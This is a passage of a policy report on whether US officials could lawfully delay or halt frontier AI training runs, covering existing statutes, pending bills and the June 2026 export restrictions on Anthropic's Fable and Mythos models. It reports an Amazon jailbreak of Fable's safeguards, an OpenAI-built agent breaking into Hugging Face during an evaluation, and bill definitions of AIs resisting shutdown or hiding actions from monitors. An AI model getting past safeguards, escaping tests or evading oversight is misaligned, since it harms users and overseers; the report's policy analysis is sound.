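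Mitch and colleagues' interviewees complained that information from the government was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with too many agencies. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single lead agency, and think CISA or the NSA may suit intelligence work better than CAISI. The memorandum instead assigns the partnerships to four officials and asks agencies to coordinate "when practicable".

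### Voluntary help or binding standards

One argument for binding standards is that developers may decline help. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) compares advanced AI developers to private nuclear facilities and argues that commercial companies can't defend themselves alone against a determined state. On this view, a light-touch approach lets the most careless company decide how much risk the country takes.

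Mitch and colleagues sketch a law that would require developers of high-risk models to register them, submit security plans, and undergo inspections and government hacking tests. If developers had to register before training, governments would also get early notice. For the worst failures, fines would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. In the example above, the daily fine is slightly more than the cost of a day's pause, so a developer would save nothing by delaying an urgent repair until the run ended.

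Mitch and colleagues expect such a law to provide the most security but also to cost industry the most. They also see a risk that companies would do only the minimum needed to pass an inspection. A cheaper option is to make security a condition of selling AI to the government, which officials could do under existing purchasing rules. That would cover only developers that want federal business, and strict terms might drive some of them away.

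The best argument for keeping help voluntary is that nobody yet knows exactly what to require. When Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with existing standards, they found no detailed standard for several important ones, including some for monitoring access to weights. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on an SL3 standard and an SL5 standard for a July workshop, so drafting is under way. A law that fixed the technical details now could force developers to spend money on the wrong things, and no developer could comply with one that required SL5 immediately.

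This argument is much weaker for the lower levels, where RAND's experts mostly agreed on the measures. Congress could require SL2 now and SL3 soon after, and leave the higher levels to joint research and voluntary help until the standards are ready. It could also require any developer that plans a very large run to accept a security visit several months beforehand. The visit would be a small burden on the developer, and the requirement would reach companies that would never have asked for one.

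## Legal power to delay or stop a training run

A developer can decline a security visit or a test and carry on training. To delay the run itself, officials need a law that lets them order the delay. The 145-day run in the last example, which starts on June 1 and takes 5 × 10^26 operations, is a good test of existing laws. Suppose that the company, its owners, its customers and the cluster are all American, that the report is complete and honest, and that nobody has evidence that the model is or will be dangerous.

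Probably no federal official could lawfully order this company to stop. Several could ask it questions, and one or two could make the run more difficult. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed the possible legal grounds for oversight. They deliberately included weak ones and still concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

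### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Act, the basis for the 2023 reporting duty, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A company that willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers risk up to a year in prison. But the section doesn't let officials suspend a company's work, even if it refuses to answer or they dislike its answers. If Commerce demanded the test company's security plans and test results and learned something alarming on day 40, the company could still go on training, because by answering it would have done all that the section requires.

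Opponents of the 2023 duty argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. This argument is much stronger against an order to stop a training run than against a survey. Bullock and colleagues think it is a poor argument against a survey, because safety testing is part of making any sophisticated product and BIS has used section 705 to study the security of aircraft manufacturing.

Title I of the Act goes further and lets the president make companies put certain contracts ahead of others, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to use these powers to hold back training. The Commerce Department could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet its conditions, or order developers that don't meet them to give other work priority. They consider either use unlikely. As of 2024, no administration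 had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the pandemic agencies used priority contracts in the traditional way, to get masks and ventilators made sooner.

More conventionally, the Pentagon could place a priority order for the cluster. The compute provider would have to fill that order first, which would delay the training run. But the government would have to pay about $4.8 million a day for the chips, so CAISI's entire annual budget would cover about two days. The government would also need a real use for the chips. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived, and a judge would probably take a similar view of an agency that rented a cluster and left it idle.

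The Act may be more useful for a pause that developers want. Competitors that agree to hold back could face an antitrust suit, but section 708 gives them a defense if they do so through a voluntary agreement approved by the president. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use such an agreement to pause, or to set a common pace for the growth of training runs. The agreement would slow the test run only if the company had joined it.

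Officials may also be unable to use the Act, because Congress renews most of it, including section 705 and Title I, for only a few years at a time. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so any use now depends on a later extension.

### Sanctions and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, but the block can take effect the day he signs the order. This power would suit a run for a Chinese customer, but the test run has no foreign customer or owner. Officials could say that foreign spies want the weights, which might justify declaring an emergency, but wanting to steal a model doesn't give a spy a property interest in it.

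Judges usually accept a president's claim that an emergency exists, but they have been stricter about what he may do in response. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, partly because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts informational materials. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. A developer ordered to halt a training run could cite both rulings, since a model's outputs are arguably information and the Act does not mention training.

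The Export Control Reform Act applies when something leaves the country, and Bullock and colleagues explain that BIS's regulations also treat showing a controlled item to a foreign national in the United States as an export. BIS can write to a single company and impose a license requirement immediately. It might tell the test company that its foreign engineers need licenses to work with the weights. The company would have to reassign people, which could slow the run, but its American staff could continue it. Companies have to take such a letter seriously because the administration used export controls against an Anthropic model in June 2026.

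A developer would find such a letter hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. The developer would have to argue that BIS had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. If the run stays in Virginia with an all-American team, the developer should win. Export regulations also generally exclude software that anyone may freely download, so BIS has less power over a developer that publishes its weights than over one that sells access to a few foreign customers.

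### Other existing laws

Bullock and colleagues also consider several laws that are even further from their original purpose.

| Law | What triggers it | What it could reach | Effect on the test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | The president proclaims a national emergency | Radio stations and some electronic devices, possibly including servers | Very doubtful |
| Conditions on federal contracts | A developer wants federal business | Anything the contract covers, including training | None unless the company has agreed to such a condition |
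| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission finds unfair or deceptive conduct | The conduct it can prove | None unless the company has misled consumers |
| Atomic Energy Act | A model reveals secret data about nuclear weapons | Disclosure of the data | None without evidence of such data |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Someone knowingly helps to make a weapon | That person | None |

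Contract conditions are the most practical of these. A developer that sells to the Pentagon could agree to give notice of large runs and to pause if a test goes badly. The government would enforce the agreement by ending the contract, so a developer that valued the run more than the contract could continue it.

Section 606(c) lets the president shut down radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Every computer emits such radiation, but the section covers only devices suitable as navigational aids at more than five miles, because Congress was worried about enemy bombers following radio signals. A court would have to read the section very broadly to apply it to a cluster.

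Courts have become less willing to stretch old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. The test run costs about $700 million in computing alone, and a claim to control all such runs would surely count as such a decision. A president who ordered a halt without citing any statute would probably do no better in court. President Truman cited no statute when he seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

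### Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409

The administration's order on frontier models gives officials no power to stop the test run either. Section 3 sets up the voluntary testing framework, and section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for developing or releasing models. Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for this language, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, secured the voluntary approach and the 30-day limit on testing, while others wanted compulsory testing.

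Section 3(c) of the White House order concerns only what section 3 authorises, so it is narrower than the explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing that the law firm Freshfields describes. Section 5(a) leaves agencies' other legal powers untouched, so if Commerce had a statutory power to license training runs, section 3(c) would not take it away. A developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c), because the order creates no enforceable rights, but its lawyers could quote the section in a case about another statute as a sign that the administration wanted a voluntary system.

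### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Commerce the missing power to suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026.

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model supplying help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

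The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is not close. If a checkpoint could already help someone design a pathogen and the weights were poorly protected, the Secretary could argue that the risk was present even though an attack might be a year away. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless, and the courts would have to decide.

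On either reading, the test run gives the Secretary no grounds for an order. An order must describe, with reasonable particularity, the acts or circumstances from which the risk arises, and a large number of operations is not such a circumstance. The company could also dispute the timing. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, a total that the test run reaches only at the end of June. Until then, the company could argue that it had no frontier model to suspend. The sponsors probably meant to cover the whole run, since their definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started training a frontier model, but they should say so more clearly.

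Early notice could still help the Secretary find evidence. A new Under Secretary for AI Security could require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to undergo an extra assessment by a licensed outside organisation when risks change significantly. The assessors would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Secretary within 72 hours. A smaller company could start the same run without this kind of assessment.

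### An order in the middle of the run

Suppose that on August 12, halfway through the run, a test shows that a checkpoint gives useful, unpublished help with a pathogen. The Secretary could serve a provisional order that day based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this by explaining in writing why there was no time.

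The company would have until August 22 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on September 21. The provisional order would lapse on September 26, so the Secretary would have five days to replace it with a final one. A final order issued on September 25 would last until December 24, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding for each renewal.

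That first pair of orders would delay the run by 134 days, almost as long as the run itself. If the chips sat idle, the delay would cost about $640 million, but the company could use them for other work. It could also resume sooner if it fixed the problem, because the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to lift an order once the risk has passed. The company could restart from the last checkpoint, so it would lose very little completed work.

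The fine for disobeying the order would be up to $10 million a day, about twice the daily cost of leaving the chips idle. On a cluster five times as large, idle chips would cost more than the fine. Managers would probably care more about the possibility of ten years in prison for a willful violation.

### How much evidence an order would need

At the company's hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something has happened, which is well short of proof. A well-documented test on a checkpoint might meet that standard, but the developer's pre-run forecast probably would not unless other evidence supported it.

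A final order also needs a written finding that states its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary who never publishes methods therefore never has to prepare the assessment. It would be better to require the Secretary to publish methods within a year and to allow the use of other evidence until then.

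The company would struggle to overturn either order in court. Before the final order replaced the provisional one, a judge could review the provisional order only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The federal trial court in Washington could set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. Judges tend to defer to agencies on technical predictions, so a careful order would probably survive.

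The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from using any other legal authority to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could not use the Defense Production Act for that purpose, for example. But the bar depends on the reason for the restriction, so an administration could claim to be worried about espionage or exports and use another law. A developer would then have to prove that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

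### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a different power on the same day. Their U.S. House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order a shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

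The text is much narrower because it lets the Secretary act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A report that a company has started training is not an incident, so this power would not apply to the test run.

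It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to training runs, even after an incident. The actions it lists are stopping a system from answering queries, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might argue that a proportionate response could include pausing a run. But the bill covers companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before, and a company has earned nothing from a model still in training. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could perhaps close this gap by rule.

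Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the bill came within days of an incident in which a frontier model hacked another AI company. An agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill might not have covered that incident, because it excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The breach began in an internal OpenAI evaluation with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied, while the Department of Homeland Security could have argued that it ended when the agent left the test.

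The process is fast in the cases the bill covers. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day. All of this would depend on CISA, which is already depleted.

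### A 72-hour order

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. The plan would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have a model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations or is "undergoing training intended to use" at least that many. The quoted wording covers the test run from June 1, which avoids the timing problem in the FRONTIER Act.

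Senior officials in named posts could halt development immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the judge considered the case, up to a fixed limit that ARI does not specify. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm".

In American administrative law, substantial evidence means roughly what a reasonable person would accept as enough, so ARI's standard may not be much stricter than the FRONTIER Act's. The more important difference is that ARI's plan requires evidence of present or imminent harm, while the FRONTIER Act requires a present or impending risk. A checkpoint that could help someone develop a pathogen might satisfy the FRONTIER Act, but under ARI's plan a judge could ask for evidence that someone was about to use it.

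ARI expects officials to need this power rarely, because it would also require developers to state in their published safety frameworks when they would stop development. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development would pause until they settled it. This requirement could stop a run earlier than an emergency order could, since the government would only have to show that the developer had reached its own stated limit. It couldn't stop the test run yet, though, because no test has shown the company to be near any limit.

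### After the November elections

None of these proposals is law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it had been since its introduction. The Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

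The elections improved their chances. Democrats won a majority of at least 259-173 in the House and 56-44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Democrats then elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Broadband Breakfast reports that he told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass the Kill Switch Act before the new members arrive.

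Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The reported changes don't concern the emergency power, but Trahan released only an outline on November 19, not the full text, so it is too early to say whether the Secretary's 45-day order will survive in its present form.

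A Democratic Congress would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

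### Whether the government should have this power

The case for an emergency power is that officials may learn something frightening during a run and have no lawful way to act on it. They would then be tempted to use an export letter, a threat to a contract or a phone call from the White House. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration's informal restrictions already contradict section 3(c). An emergency law would at least make officials put their reasons in writing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would also have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish the final orders, with redactions.

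The main worry is that a Secretary of Commerce might use the power against a company the president dislikes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule them, and the company's first hearing would be before the Secretary or someone the Secretary chose. An unfounded order could idle the test cluster for 45 days, costing $216 million, before a judge looked at the evidence. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which limits the damage, but a single well-timed order might still be enough to put a developer behind a competitor.

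ARI's plan handles this better, because an official with no evidence would have to face a judge within days. But 72 hours is very little time to prepare a technical case that may rest on classified tests. One compromise is to give the government ten days to go to court. At $4.8 million a day, a baseless order would then cost the developer $48 million, which is still a lot but much less than under the FRONTIER Act.

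Lost competitiveness is a harder objection to weigh. An American order would not bind a Chinese developer, which could catch up during a long pause. Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to oversee AI "without undermining American innovation" by concentrating on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That focus protects small companies, but the largest developers are the ones competing with Chinese developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the industry's best-known figure, a trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that estimate doesn't measure what a pause would cost.

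A narrow order would reduce that cost. The Secretary could let training continue but forbid internal use of the model, or pause the run until the developer moved the checkpoints to safer storage. In the pathogen example, either order might deal with most of the danger within a few weeks. A full stop makes more sense if further training is itself the problem, for instance because the model keeps escaping its training environment.

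If officials could stop a training run without any evidence of danger, every large run would in effect need their permission. Some people will still think a power that can't be used on the test run is too weak. Congress could require permission, or it could require a short waiting period before each large run so that officials had time to examine it. It should do either one openly, with deadlines and staff, rather than by stretching the meaning of "emergency".

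A more serious weakness is that most of the evidence would come from the developer. If a bad result on a checkpoint can lead to a four-month halt, a developer has a reason to test checkpoints less often or wait until the run is over. The government could counter this by requiring tests at fixed points in the run, for example after every 10^26 operations, and having someone other than the developer carry them out. The test run would then have its first independent results at the end of June, with almost four months of training left.

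## The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026

In June 2026, six weeks before members of Congress introduced the two emergency bills, the US government got two frontier models switched off worldwide in about a day. Anthropic had finished training both, and customers were already using them, so the shutdown didn't interrupt a training run. The shutdown is still the clearest case of a government acting against a frontier model, and officials had known about the coming launch for weeks.

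### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that the company claimed the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

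Officials therefore had nothing to forbid, and seem to have spent April and May mostly on preparation. Lau, Frame and Lennett report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the lead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, describes ten weeks of work with the Treasury, the Commerce Department (including CAISI), the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and national-security agencies. The preparation led to Executive Order 14409 of June 2, but the order's testing framework was not ready until August, too late for Anthropic's next launch.

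The government was also a user of the model and was on bad terms with its developer, Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The NSA reportedly kept its access to Mythos under a limited waiver. This history makes the government's motives in June harder to judge.

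### What officials knew before the launch

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the models' system card (a technical report), Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks, so officials had known for two months roughly what such a model could do. On June 9 the public could use one for the first time, with only the safeguards keeping them from its full abilities.

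Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Both accounts come from the company's side, and Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* relays a conflicting report that the administration had tried to stop the release beforehand. That report traces back to Axios, whose detailed account puts the failed attempt on June 12, three days after the launch, so the report may describe the same attempt but misdate it.

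According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and UK AISI both helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Together with private organisations and Anthropic staff, they spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

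Anthropic did not name the American agency that took part in these tests, and no agency appears to have published its findings. CAISI has tested Fable's original safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considers them extraordinarily strong, but it may have reached that view only after the order. Nothing public shows that any test before launch influenced the decision to act, which seems to have been based on a report from Amazon.

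### Thursday night to Friday night

Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider and one of its largest investors, told officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the NSA concluded that users could get past the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

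Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing it. A company source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat they did not describe. Anthropic left the models up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

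Lutnick had told Anthropic that it needed a license to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that evening, and even a list of account holders would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that customers build models into their own software, so a foreign employee may be using one through an internal tool. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone, although Lutnick had not explicitly ordered a shutdown.

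The government went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in about 24 hours. The same department took 17 months after its agents visited Megaspeed to add that company to the Entity List. The department had no written procedure for restricting a model, but it acted quickly in this case because several companies had reached senior officials directly and those officials wanted to act.

### How serious the flaw was

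Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. He did not explain the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The underlying worry is reasonable, because if Fable's safeguards failed completely, every customer would in effect have Mythos 5.

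Anthropic replied that nothing like this had happened. On June 12 it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. On June 30 it gave a slightly less reassuring account, saying that Fable had in one case produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But by then Anthropic had given the same task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones and one from a Chinese developer, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

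Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the report, and few other outsiders can have seen it, so this is not a fully independent check. Still, the comparison with other models would be easy to refute if it were wrong, and officials don't seem to have publicly tried to refute it.

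On this evidence, the safeguards had a real but small gap. With one alarming report and a quick confirmation from the NSA, officials could defend a weekend pause, but keeping Fable from the public for 18 days is much harder to defend.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used the department's power to write to a single company, in what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a power in the 2018 export-control statute to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

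The regulation names particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so the people newly cut off were mostly allies, foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Officials could reply that a Chinese agency can hide behind an account in Canada. That is a good reason to check customers more carefully, but it does little to justify barring a Canadian engineer who works at Anthropic.

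The order also assumed that a person who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The department's best argument is that a competitor could use the answers to copy the model through distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal analysis of the order in Harvard Law Review, responds by comparing models to ordinary programs. Someone with a finished program can sometimes work out its source code with effort, yet export rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The possibility of copying a model through its answers seems no stronger a reason to treat those answers as exports.

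The government has a stronger case against employees who handle the weights, because access to weights probably counts as receiving the technology. A developer that received such a letter about its foreign engineers during a training run would therefore have a weaker case in court than Fable's customers would.

The Next Web (2026) reported that one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order canceled. The San Jose company, which makes AI tools for lawyers and has developers in Canada, argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and that losing Fable threatened the company's survival. The department withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

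Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, including Obernolte and Lieu, also sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, when officials first raised their concerns and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation with other agencies and the public notice that the 2018 statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They wanted answers by June 26, but none seem to be public. Trahan objected that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models.

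Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for using it. That power is a little less secure than the argument suggests, because nobody has defended it in court. This hardly mattered in practice, because Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated.

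### How the restrictions ended

According to Lau and colleagues, White House officials first told *Wired* that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. No developer could honestly promise that. Anthropic had said at launch that a perfect defense against jailbreaks was probably impossible, and security experts agreed that the demand might be impossible to meet.

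On June 26, Lutnick let roughly 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than the public version, but it came back first because officials could choose who used it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of recipients "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The order had barred them from using the model for two weeks, while the company was trying to repair its safeguards.

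Fable took longer because the agencies disagreed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by June 27 several had decided it could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and releases for future ones, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. The classifier is a sensible fix, but it falls far short of the guarantee that officials had first demanded.

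Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The word "approve" is odd because the government had ruled out mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409 four weeks earlier. The department also kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

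### GPT-5.6

At the White House's request, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models on June 26, the day access to Mythos 5 was partly restored. OpenAI had shown the government what the models could do and had not planned to restrict them. It released them first to a small group of American organisations that the White House had vetted. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office handled the consultation, according to Lau and colleagues. A wider release followed in July.

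Nobody had reported a flaw in GPT-5.6's safeguards, and the administration seems to have acted on the models' abilities alone. This fits what an official had told Axios two weeks earlier, that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defenses first. The administration did not publicly impose a license requirement or issue any other formal order.

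OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". The company said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, said the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, but he also knew the administration well.

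Officials also restricted OpenAI, a competitor that had cooperated, which weakens the theory that the June order was only revenge for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. The quarrel may still have made the order harsher. Officials made a request to OpenAI before release, but gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline after release. The timing made a large difference to customers, because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6, while some of Fable's users had automated work stop halfway through a task.

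### What earlier notice would have changed

If Anthropic had told the government about the training run behind Fable and Mythos on the day it started, officials would have learned the expected compute, the dates and perhaps a forecast of strong cyber abilities. They could not have learned about Amazon's jailbreak, because it exploited a weakness in safeguards that Anthropic was still building shortly before release. The company doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before launch.

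More testing before release might have found the jailbreak. Amazon reported it about two days after the launch, though it isn't clear when its researchers started looking. But Fable had already been tested for thousands of hours, and a public release lets far more people look for flaws than any agency could employ. Some flaws will turn up only after release, however early the government hears about a training run.

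A longer warning would have helped more with the response. Anthropic observed afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is bad enough to act on, and proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with it than with tools that are already available?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
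- How easily can other people find it?

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first question and low on the second. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic told officials that the technique was relatively simple. Officials would probably have asked for a repair within days and left the model running. A developer shouldn't be alone in scoring jailbreaks of its own models, but CAISI could have checked this one over a weekend if the two sides had agreed on the questions in May.

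With more time, officials could also have drawn up the list of trusted organisations before the launch, instead of two weeks after the shutdown, and decided what would happen to the developer's foreign staff. They could have named one person to speak for all the agencies. If Anthropic's account is right, it had the government's approval on June 9 and lost it on June 12, and by late June the agencies still disagreed about whether Fable was safe.

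Early notice would have been most valuable for repairing software, because repairs take months and protect a network whether or not a model's safeguards hold. If agencies had learned of Mythos Preview's expected cyber abilities during training, they could have started looking for weaknesses in their most important systems well before the April announcement. They would still have had to search with older tools until Anthropic gave them the model.

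## Compulsory notice in the European Union and American states

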